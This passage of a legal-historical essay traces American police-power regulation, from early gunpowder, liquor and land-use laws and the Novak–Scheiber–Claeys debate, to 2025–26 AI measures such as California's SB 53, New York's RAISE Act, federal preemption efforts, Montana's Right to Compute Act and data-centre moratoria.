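Many historians have dismissed these legislatures as incompetent, often citing James Iredell's remark in 1780 that North Carolina's laws were "the vilest collection of trash ever formed by a legislative body". Novak traced the remark to a letter that Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote to his wife during a miserable journey. In it he also complained about the roads, the bridges and the size of a doctor's wife, and admitted that he had only skimmed the laws for a few minutes.

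Novak concludes that America never had an age of laissez-faire or weak government. He does show that the revolutionaries were willing to use a great deal of coercion, though they did so in wartime. The reaction against the revolutionary state legislatures is also part of the founding. Madison thought the states had passed too many laws, changed them too often and treated people unjustly, and the Constitution he helped write forbade them to issue paper money or impair contracts.

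### Laws on the books

Reviewers admired the research in Novak's 1996 book, and Hovenkamp (1997) called it comprehensive and well documented. Harry Scheiber, a legal historian who had been writing about public rights for thirty years, also admired the research but rejected much of Novak's conclusion. In *Private Rights and Public Power* (1997), he doubted that officials had enforced the laws as thoroughly as Novak believed.

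Novak's best argument was that every case he had read involved a law that somebody had enforced, and that these cases were a small fraction of all enforcement. Scheiber replied that nobody knows how much more enforcement there was. A reported appeal may come from a town that prosecuted offenders every week or from one that did so once in ten years. Novak conceded that the surviving records cannot settle the matter.

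Scheiber offered an example from his years in the archives of Ohio's canals. In 1844 the state built a giant reservoir in Mercer County. Local people feared for their health and wanted the trees cleared from the land it would flood. The legislature ordered the canal officials to do this, but they ignored the order. A mob then broke the reservoir's banks and drained it, and a grand jury cleared the culprits.

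This is good evidence that regulation was inefficient, but hardly evidence of individualism. The people of Mercer County, their legislature and the grand jury all seem to have thought that public health mattered more than the canal.

Scheiber also asked why people so devoted to the common good would not pay for it. Americans resisted taxes of more than about 2 to 4 per cent of national income, so their governments had few officials. Towns could save money by leaving enforcement to private people, as New York did when it rewarded informers with the gunpowder they reported. But Scheiber thinks many rules of this kind went unenforced.

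Novak's cases may also be untypical. Nearly all of the health and fire laws he discusses applied in towns, while 63 per cent of American workers were still in farming in 1840. Scheiber read the letters from farmers and millers to the canal authorities and found almost no mention of rules controlling their daily work.

Finally, he questioned what the regulations were for. Willard Hurst, the leading historian of nineteenth-century American law, had studied how Wisconsin governed its rivers for the lumber trade and concluded that the test of a law was whether it raised production. Regulation can raise production as easily as it can restrain business. New York's canal code of 1846 had 500 provisions, and the boats would have stopped moving without something like it.

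In the Carolinas, small farmers who fished for food petitioned against dams that kept fish from coming upriver. They appealed to the common good and their traditional rights. Commercial fisheries downstream answered that an open market would feed far more people. The legislature adopted a few mild rules that applied to everyone, which in practice favoured the commercial fisheries, and most of the fish disappeared. Both sides claimed to speak for the public, so no one could choose between them just by appealing to the maxim that the people's welfare is the supreme law.

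These objections weaken Novak's picture of daily life more than his account of the law. A judge who upheld a limit on gunpowder accepted the legislature's power to set it, even if the town's officers did not go on to enforce it. Novak's cases therefore still provide much evidence about whether Americans thought such a limit legitimate, but finding out whether it prevented explosions requires the enforcement records that Scheiber says are missing.

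But even the judges did not consistently side with the public. Chief Justice Shaw, who wrote the *Alger* opinion on the Boston wharf, also held in 1842 that a railway owed nothing to an engineer who had lost his hand through another employee's mistake. Shaw reasoned that the engineer had accepted the risk in return for his wages. Scheiber concludes that three ideas competed throughout the period: the rights of the public, the established rights of owners and the pursuit of economic growth.

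### Regulation as the protection of rights

The law professors Richard Epstein, Randy Barnett and Eric Claeys have a different view of what regulating meant. Epstein argues that when Locke wrote about the "regulation" of property, he probably meant rules that made dealings orderly, such as a public record of land sales, and rules that stopped one owner from using his property in ways that encroached on another's rights. In Epstein's view, Locke was not thinking of anything like rent control. Epstein relies partly on Barnett's research into the word "regulate" in the Constitution. Barnett applies a similar idea to the states in *Restoring the Lost Constitution* (2004), where he argues that they may prohibit wrongful acts and regulate rightful ones to protect other people's rights, but may not ban something merely because most voters think it immoral.

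The most exact version comes from Claeys (2025), in *Police Regulation*, who defines the power to regulate as the power to "make rights regular". He thinks a just regulation can do this in any of three ways:

- It can make a vague right definite, as Shaw wanted to do by fixing how far a slaughterhouse must be from a village.
- It can stop people from violating each other's rights.
- It can rearrange everybody's rights so that each owner gains from the limits on the others. Claeys calls this an average reciprocity of advantage, and a ban on wooden buildings in a crowded street is a fair example.

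According to Claeys, a law that does none of these things may still be just, but the government has to defend it as something other than a regulation.

Claeys (2008), in *Takings, Regulations, and Natural Property Rights*, argues that nineteenth-century state judges recognized regulatory takings in substance long before 1922, when most scholars think Holmes invented the idea in the Pennsylvania coal case. The judges distinguished regulations, which secured an owner's natural rights, from "invasions of right", which took part of his property even if nobody set foot on it.

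Epstein makes the more sweeping argument that natural law, social contract, tradition and utility all lead to much the same rules about property, so any judge who takes the question seriously will arrive at them. He calls this "necessary history", half in jest. It is a respectable argument about what judges should do, but it is not evidence of what they did, because Epstein can always reply that a judge who reached some other result in 1823 was not being serious enough.

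### Laws that separate the two readings

New York's 28-pound limit on gunpowder cannot settle this dispute, because both sides can explain it. Novak can say that the shopkeeper held his stock subject to the public good, and Claeys can say that the powder threatened the neighbours. The useful evidence comes from laws that restricted or burdened people who were not harming or endangering their neighbours.

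In 1841 Alabama's Supreme Court upheld a Mobile ordinance that fixed the price and weight of bread. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the United States Supreme Court let Illinois limit what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. The natural-rights reading suggests that judges should have objected to such price controls, because a baker who charges too much for bread has not injured anyone's property.

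*Munn* supports Novak less than it appears to, because nine firms controlled the warehouses and agreed their prices together, and a believer in natural rights can accept control of a monopoly. Scheiber notes that English law had imposed duties on mills, ferries and markets with monopolies since the fifteenth century. The exception for monopolies is harder to extend to bakers. But Novak concedes that New York repealed some of its market laws for a considerable time after merchants attacked them, so Americans were far from agreement on regulating prices.

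Liquor laws give clearer support to Novak. If the states could act only to protect rights, judges should have regularly struck down prohibition laws. *Wynehamer* struck one down, but it was, in Scheiber's words, "almost unique" before the Civil War. Defenders of the natural-rights reading can answer that drink causes violence and poverty, as New York's legislature claimed in the title of its 1855 act. But if a lawful sale counts as a harm because some buyers will later behave badly, very little remains outside the state's power.

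Cases on public works support the same conclusion. In *Callender v. Marsh* (1823), Boston had lowered a street and exposed the foundations of a man's house. Massachusetts's highest court denied him compensation, saying that anyone who buys a lot on a hill should foresee that the public may want the street lowered. His house had not harmed anyone, and he plainly lost more than he gained.

In *People v. Platt* (1819), however, New York's Supreme Court ruled for the owners of dams that kept salmon from going up the Saranac River. The legislature had passed laws against such dams without compensating the owners. The judges held that the state had to pay because the river had never been navigable and was therefore private. They added that they did not doubt the legislature's power to act for the public good "within the pale of the constitution". Massachusetts had made most of its mill owners open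 passages for fish at their own expense, but its courts took the view that the public already had a right in those rivers.

*Platt* is very hard to reconcile with absolute public rights. It is what Claeys would expect, because the judges asked what the owners' property included before deciding whether the law had taken any of it. The two cases together fit Scheiber's account better than either rival's. American legislatures could do much more than prevent harm, and most judges let them. But some judges enforced limits, which they found in the owner's rights.

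The laws that excluded people are a problem for both readings. The Illinois ban on Black migrants fits Novak's description of a community that defined its own welfare and subordinated private rights to it. A natural-rights theorist can condemn the ban more easily, but then has to admit that the court which upheld it had a different theory.

Both readings are about how far the power extended, but Morag-Levine argues in *Common Law, Civil Law, and the Administrative State* (2007) that the later nineteenth-century dispute was mainly about who should decide whether a measure was necessary. One side wanted judges and juries to have the final say, while the other preferred legislators and expert officials, as on the European continent. Legislators could defend almost any law as serving health, safety or morals, so it mattered a great deal who checked the claim. In *Lochner*, New York defended its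 limit on bakers' hours as a health law, and the majority replied that judges would decide whether it was one.

Her account helps explain why two New York courts treated health laws so differently. The judges in *Coates* let the city council decide whether burials were dangerous, whereas Earl decided for himself in *Jacobs* that tobacco was not dangerous.

### A duty to govern

Rodriguez takes a position between Novak's and Epstein's. He thinks the police power was very broad but "never intended to be limitless", and that officials must not interfere with liberty or property arbitrarily or unreasonably. He also warns against looking for a single true account of what the founders wanted, because they wanted both energetic government and secure property.

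Rodriguez finds the source of the police power in the state constitutions, while Novak emphasises the common law and Claeys emphasises natural rights. In Rodriguez's account, the people set up governments to promote their welfare, so officials are obliged as well as permitted to govern.

This idea of a duty makes sense of the Supreme Court's holding, in the Boston beer case and the second New Orleans slaughterhouse case, that a legislature could not bargain away its power to protect public health. A man who is merely permitted to build on his land can promise his neighbour that he won't, but a trustee cannot promise not to use a power he holds for somebody else. Scheiber points out that lawyers in both the English and the continental traditions regarded the sovereign as a trustee for the public good.

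The duty is much harder to enforce than the limits. An owner can sue if a city unlawfully closes his business, but people who live near a powder store usually cannot force the city to close it. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the United States Supreme Court held that the federal Constitution does not generally require a state to protect people from private violence. A state constitution could demand more, but usually only voters can hold a legislature to the duty Rodriguez describes.

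A duty to promote the public welfare can also encourage officials to do things they should not. The legislators who kept Black people out of Illinois could have said they were doing their duty. Rodriguez's limits are therefore essential to his position, but they depend heavily on the vague word "unreasonably".

### Mill on selling poison

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) provides a liberal test that does not depend on natural rights. Mill argued from utility rather than abstract right that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others.

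In the last chapter Mill applied this principle to business. He wrote that "trade is a social act", because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests. He thought most restrictions on trade were foolish, but he did not think they violated the principle of liberty. He put rules against adulterated goods and rules protecting workers in dangerous jobs in the same class. On this view, the Explosives Act could require factory workers to wear pocketless clothes without raising any question about their employer's liberty.

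Mill objected much more strongly to laws that made a product hard to get, and he did so on behalf of the buyer. His examples included the Maine Law, a liquor ban that other states copied, and restrictions on poisons. He would therefore have agreed with the result in *Wynehamer* but not with Judge Comstock's reason, which was to protect the dealer's stock.

Poisons are a difficult case because people buy arsenic to kill rats and occasionally to commit murder. Mill wrote that the state could ban poison if murder were its only use, but restrictions on its sale also hinder people who buy it for innocent purposes. He accepted that the state may act before a crime or accident happens. But he warned that this preventive power is "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty", than the power to punish, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

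He then compared several possible rules. He accepted a warning label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the product is poisonous. He rejected a requirement that every buyer get a doctor's certificate, which would always be expensive and sometimes impossible. He preferred a register in which the seller wrote down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what he bought and what he said it was for. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. These rules would delay an honest buyer by only a few minutes and would leave evidence against a murderer.

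Parliament had already made a similar rule for arsenic in 1851. It also required sellers to colour arsenic sold in small amounts with soot or indigo, so that people would not mistake it for flour or sugar.

Mill made a slightly different argument about accidents. If a man is about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought that anyone could seize him and pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, people should warn him and let him choose. This applies when the risk is to the man himself. Mill had written in the previous chapter that "a definite risk of damage" to other people is enough to take the matter out of the province of liberty.

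Most of the old safety laws pass Mill's test. Fifty barrels of gunpowder next to a street in Brooklyn put the neighbours at definite risk, whether or not the owner was careless. New York's limit still allowed a householder more powder than he was likely to use. Chicago's 1851 ordinance is more doubtful, because even a hunter with a flask of powder needed a permit. Mill does not say how likely or serious a harm must be for the risk to count as definite, so his test is least helpful where experts disagree about whether there is any danger.

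Mill's register also has a limit that he did not discuss. It works against poisoners because they hope to escape and usually kill only a few people. It does little to stop someone who does not care about getting caught, and it does nothing for the victims of an accident. If one sale could kill thousands of people, even a good record of the buyer's address would help little. Anyone adapting the register to users of powerful AI models would have to consider how much harm a single user could do.

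### What was lawful and what is just

The historians and the lawyers in this dispute are often answering different questions. John, in *Regulatory History by the Book*, observes that Novak, a historian by training who now teaches law, makes claims about what the law ought to be that courts might come to accept. Epstein, Barnett and Claeys do the same. Such claims are legitimate, but they make it easy to slide from what was lawful in 1830 to what the Constitution allows now, and from there to what is just.

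Judges now give less constitutional protection than their predecessors did to property and business, and much more to racial minorities, religious services and gun owners. Since *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), federal judges have upheld most economic regulation if a legislature could have had any rational basis for it. Laitos (2025) argues that nearly ninety years of this deference have allowed the police power over property to grow unchecked. Owners usually lose, but "unchecked" is too strong, because the beachfront owner in *Lucas* and the farmers in *Cedar Point* both won.

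Old laws still matter in some modern cases because judges have made history part of the test, as they did for guns in *Bruen* and for land in *Lucas*. A historian's answer can decide who wins such a case, but it doesn't show that the winner deserved to win.

In several of the cases, whether the measure was lawful is a different question from whether it was right. The Illinois ban on Black migrants was lawful in 1864, according to the state's Supreme Court. It would be unconstitutional today, and it was always unjust. Los Angeles acted lawfully when it closed Hadacheck's brickyard without paying him, and it might well win again now, but he had a strong moral claim to compensation for part of his loss. New York's ban on making cigars in tenements was unconstitutional in 1885, but it may have been a good law.

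A long practice can show that a restriction is workable, and it can refute the claim that Americans never tolerated such restrictions. It is poor evidence that the restriction was fair, partly because many of the people it hurt could not vote. An old law helps justify a restriction only if the reason behind the law was good. New York's limit on gunpowder had a reason that is good regardless of its age: a merchant should not be able to put a sleeping family at risk of an explosion to save himself a trip to the powder magazine.

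## Who may use these powers over AI today

American states can regulate AI under the police power, and Congress can regulate it under its power over interstate commerce, because companies train and sell AI models across state lines. Congress can also displace state laws, which is called preemption, but by early December 2026 it had not done so for the companies that build the most capable models. California and New York had passed their own laws, and Illinois legislators had taken up a bill on the subject, SB 315.

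### California and New York

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The act covers any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

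A large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

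The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. It may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a serious danger.

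Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A large developer can pay at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue.

The plan resembles the special rules that the Explosives Act made factory owners write for their workers, but the Home Office had to approve those rules, whereas nobody in California has to approve a developer's plan. A developer that promises little has few commitments it could break, although it must publish them, so customers and journalists can compare them with a rival's.

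New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York copied California's definitions and most of its duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

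The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 was much tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that its maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The bill also forbade a large developer to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that the final law omits.

New York's law has a requirement that slightly resembles a licence. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only has to identify the company, its main owners and the people officials should contact. The developer must also pay its share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which administers the law. Because the developer does not have to show that the model is safe,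 the requirement is closer to the registration that the Explosives Act required of a shopkeeper than to the licence it required of a factory.

Neither law gives officials a specific power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Both leave other legal remedies in place, so an attorney general could still ask a court to treat a model as a public nuisance. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge about one model at a time, as the Brooklyn prosecutor had to do with fifty barrels of gunpowder in 1806. California's cities cannot create the missing power themselves, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

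### Preemption without a statute

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to get Congress to suspend them. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on the laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The moratorium would have blocked the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones. This raised a constitutional question, because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to legislate. But Congress can give companies a federal right to do business free of state rules, so a carefully written moratorium would probably have been lawful.

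President Trump then sought a similar result through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

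Butler is right about the order itself, which binds federal officials and leaves every state law in force. To block a state law, the task force has to show in court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission took the second approach in a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado's law was mainly about discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Even if the Commission is right about laws like Colorado's, it is hard to see which federal scheme a duty to report accidents would conflict with.

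No court decided whether Colorado's law was valid. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

The bill most likely to settle the matter is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers above the same 10^26 threshold. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft that would have displaced state laws for three years. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are most of what SB 53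 and the RAISE Act cover.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that reverses this approach. Under what she calls floor preemption, federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave stronger ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement.

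Her prospects improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so they will probably need Trump's signature. A floor would also give courts the new task of deciding which law is more protective, for example if Congress required a detailed incident report within ten days and New York required a brief one within three.

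### State laws that reach other states

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that frontier AI is a national matter regardless of what Congress has done so far. In his view, the police power lets a state protect its own residents, for example by regulating how local schools or doctors use AI. But a company usually trains one model for the whole country, so if California sets conditions on training, Texans would be subject to rules made by legislators they cannot vote for. Frazier thinks decisions with such large effects on the national economy and national security belong to Congress.

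The gunpowder laws give him some support. Maryland could order powder out of Baltimore, but nobody thought it could order a mill in Delaware to stop making it. But Maryland did not need that power, since it could search for the powder when it arrived. A model trained in Texas might help someone attack a hospital in New York without any physical goods crossing the border for an inspector to find.

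The Supreme Court has recently been fairly tolerant of state laws with effects elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) it upheld a California law against selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised almost all the pigs. Farmers argued that California was in effect regulating barns in Iowa. Justice Gorsuch answered that the Constitution does not forbid a state law merely because it changes business practices in other states, as long as the law does not favour local firms.

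The case helps a state that sets conditions on the models companies offer to its residents. It helps less when a state tries to control training that takes place entirely elsewhere, for a model that nobody in the state uses. New York's drafters seem to have recognized this difference, because the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such clause, though this matters less while so many of the leading developers are in California.

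Industry's complaint is more practical. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Those laws do conflict, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not. A developer can meet both laws' deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 when somebody is in imminent danger.

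The CCIA has also estimated that displacing state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster adoption would be. Because the figure covers all kinds of state AI laws, it is almost no help in estimating the cost of requiring a handful of rich companies to publish safety plans.

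Defenders of state authority partly agree with Frazier. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature who has proposed his own safety bill, told the same audience that states should keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. On 22 November the National Governors Association divided responsibility similarly, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division, the federal government would handle the risks that SB 53 covers.

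They disagree mostly about what should happen in the meantime. Fiefia objected to a three-year bar on state laws because three years is "a lifetime in AI". Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Frazier's argument shows why a federal law would be better for this kind of risk, since no state can protect itself from a model trained in a neighboring state. But it is a poor reason to remove state laws before there is a federal law to replace them.

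### Montana's right to compute

Montana has gone in the opposite direction from California. Its Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, restrains the state's own officials.

The Act begins by finding that the right to own and use computing tools is part of two rights in Montana's constitution, the right to acquire and possess property and the right to free expression. The section that protects property also gives everyone the right to pursue safety, health and happiness "in all lawful ways", and it lists a right to "a clean and healthful environment" before the right to property. It adds that these rights carry responsibilities. In 2024 Montana's Supreme Court relied on the environmental right when it struck down a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases. A family living next to a data centre could therefore appeal to the same section as the company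 that owns the data centre.

The link to expression is also looser than the Act suggests. The Act gives the same protection to publishing code to communicate ideas and to running a hundred thousand chips in a warehouse. Courts have treated the published code as speech, but a judge would normally be much more willing to uphold a safety rule about the warehouse, even if the chips eventually produce text.

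It defines computational resources to include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning, so the protection covers both a student's laptop and a frontier developer's largest training run.

Under the Act's central clause, the state, its agencies and its towns may restrict the private ownership or use of computing for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is strict scrutiny, the test that New York's pandemic limits on attendance at worship failed. The Act describes a compelling interest as one of the highest order that less restrictive means cannot achieve.

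It then gives examples of interests that qualify. The state may require a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure such as a power plant. Another section of the Act imposes this requirement, and whoever uses AI in this way must write the policy with recognised standards in mind. The state may also act against people who deceive or defraud the public, and against those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes. It may prevent or abate common-law nuisances from the physical infrastructure of data centres.

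This reverses the older presumption that owners hold their property subject to reasonable regulation. Nineteenth-century judges usually upheld a safety law unless the owner could show a glaring fault in it. Under Montana's Act, the government must show that its restriction is necessary. New York's 28-pound limit on gunpowder would have been hard to defend under that test. A merchant with a dry stone cellar could have argued that inspecting cellars was a less restrictive way to protect his neighbours. The limit also applied to careful owners as well as careless ones, which narrow tailoring is meant to prevent.

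A catastrophe caused by AI is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, and a judge would almost certainly accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. Proving necessity would be harder. If experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous and it has not yet hurt anyone, a developer could argue that the state has demonstrated nothing, or that better security would make a ban unnecessary. The Act would therefore hinder regulators most when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually is before the first accident.

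The Act offers less protection than it seems to, for two reasons. First, it protects computing only "for lawful purposes". If the legislature made it a crime to train a certain kind of model, prosecutors could argue that the training was no longer lawful and the Act did not apply. Judges might well reject that reading because it would leave very little of the right, but they would have to find some other meaning for the words. Second, the Act is an ordinary statute. It restrains counties and state agencies, but a later legislature can repeal or override it unless the courts accept the finding that Montana's constitution already protects computing.

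New Hampshire legislators proposed avoiding this weakness by putting a right to compute into the state constitution. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, adapted Montana's statute for other states to copy, and Ohio legislators introduced a version in 2025.

### Stopping the data centres

The nuisance exception in Montana's Act covers data centres, the part of AI that local officials most often try to restrict. A data centre may use as much electricity as a city. Cooling it often takes a great deal of water, and the fans can be loud. Towns and counties can deal with these problems through powers over land that they have held for generations.

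Texas acted on a larger scale on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's power grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) reported that about 300 large projects faced possible delays but many others were outside the order.

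On 21 September Abbott went further and told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was finished. The order had no fixed end date, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

The second pause lasted about eight weeks. By 16 November the agency was issuing permits again, although ERCOT's full findings were not due until 10 December. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by the end of November that the pause on grid connections had ended. A developer could therefore get permission to build a data centre but might not be able to connect it to the grid. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised an immediate moratorium when she takes office in January.

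Texas was worried mainly about electricity. By August more than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect to the grid, about nine-tenths of them data centres. Their requests totalled some 474 gigawatts, roughly five times the most the Texas grid has ever supplied at once, though many of the projects will never be built. The auditors also asked about water, cooling, noise, lighting, traffic, subsidies and ownership, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. They did not ask what models a company would train in the building.

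California's seven data-centre laws of September 2026 have a similar focus. National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026) describes rules on reporting energy and water use, on environmental review, and on making data centres pay for the grid improvements they need.

Developers have challenged many of the local pauses, usually called moratoria, with mixed results so far. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) says that there is little case law and that courts will probably reject a permanent ban on a lawful use of land, which is why local governments prefer a temporary halt while they study the problem.

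Some local governments lose because they lack the authority. Hill County, Texas, voted three to two in May 2026 for a one-year moratorium on data centres outside its towns. A company with rights to buy 800 acres sued in federal court, claiming that the county had no power to pass the measure and had taken its property without paying. The county repealed the moratorium and adopted an approval process instead. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026) treats the repeal as a sign that Texas counties cannot generally halt such projects. The firm writes for data-centre investors, and a county may give up a good case because it cannot afford to fight it. Still, the argument about authority looks stronger than the one about property, because the pause was much shorter than the Lake Tahoe building ban, which the Supreme Court did not treat as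 a total loss of the land's value.

In Logan County, Illinois, the data center moratorium failed without a lawsuit. The county's own state's attorney declared it invalid, which let a $5 billion project go forward for review (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

Other governments have lacked evidence. In September a court struck down a freeze on data centers in Imperial County, California, because the county had not shown a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, which an emergency moratorium requires. Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, adds that the county was already preparing a new freeze. The court required evidence of the threat, whereas New York's judges in 1827 had let a city council establish necessity merely by passing its ban on burials.

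Local governments have also won. KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026) reports that a Missouri judge refused in November to suspend Springfield's moratorium because the developer had not shown that it was suffering irreparable harm. A county elsewhere in the state had lost a similar fight in October. A Texas judge dismissed a suit demanding automatic approval for two projects in Hood County, according to Rivas Valenzuela's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a case partly because the developer was inconsistent about what sort of property it claimed to have lost, but the developer may sue again.

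Phoenix faces a rule that would have pleased Hadacheck, the Los Angeles brickmaker. In 2006 Arizona voters passed a law requiring governments to compensate owners when a new land-use rule lowers the value of their land, unless the rule protects public health or safety. A company that had bought industrial land in 2021 for a data centre now wants more than $54 million, because in 2025 the city began to require special permits. KJZZ's *Court* (2026) reported that a judge would make Phoenix prove that its ordinance was necessary to protect health, and set a hearing for 17 November. (Los Angeles could have said the same of brick smoke, so Hadacheck might still have lost.)

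These powers slow AI development only indirectly, and they are poorly suited to addressing the danger from the models. A data centre that is quiet, recycles its water and supplies its own power could satisfy every one of these rules while training a very dangerous model, whereas one that only stores people's photographs could fail them because it is noisy. A company refused in one county can often build in another, perhaps in a different state. And if a county cited noise when its real aim was to stop AI, a developer could accuse it of using a health rule as a pretext, as Charlestown did against the Catholic bishop in 1832.

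### Europe, Britain and the White House

The European Union has given its regulators much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most capable ones. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

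However, the Commission does not license models in advance. A developer must tell it about a model powerful enough to come under the extra duties, but can release the model in Europe without waiting for approval. Under the Explosives Act, by contrast, a gunpowder factory needed approval before it could open.

Britain has the simplest constitutional position and the least law on AI. Parliament is sovereign, so it could ban the training of a dangerous model. Ministers promised legislation in 2024 to regulate developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies, but has no statutory power to block their release.

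The American federal government has also relied on agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Some of these promises go beyond what California requires, but the accord is voluntary, so the government cannot sue a company for breaking it, for example by dismissing its auditor.

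## Which of the old instruments would work on dangerous AI

A binding law could compel the companies that signed the White House accord, but its supporters would have to explain why the state may restrict a company that has not hurt anyone. The old cases suggest an argument:

1. A liberal state may restrain a trade because of the danger it creates for other people, before anyone is hurt and without proving that the owner was careless.
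2. Some AI development creates a danger at least as great as the trades that states restrained in this way.
3. A liberal state may therefore restrain that AI development.

Rodriguez (2024), in *Good Governing*, defends a modern version of the first premise. He would extend *sic utere tuo* to harms that have not happened yet and are "perhaps even speculative", and his examples include threats from deep learning, the method behind current AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues for something like the second premise. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and he wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development. He takes his precedents from nuclear treaties and reactor inspectors, not from the regulation of gunpowder and slaughterhouses.

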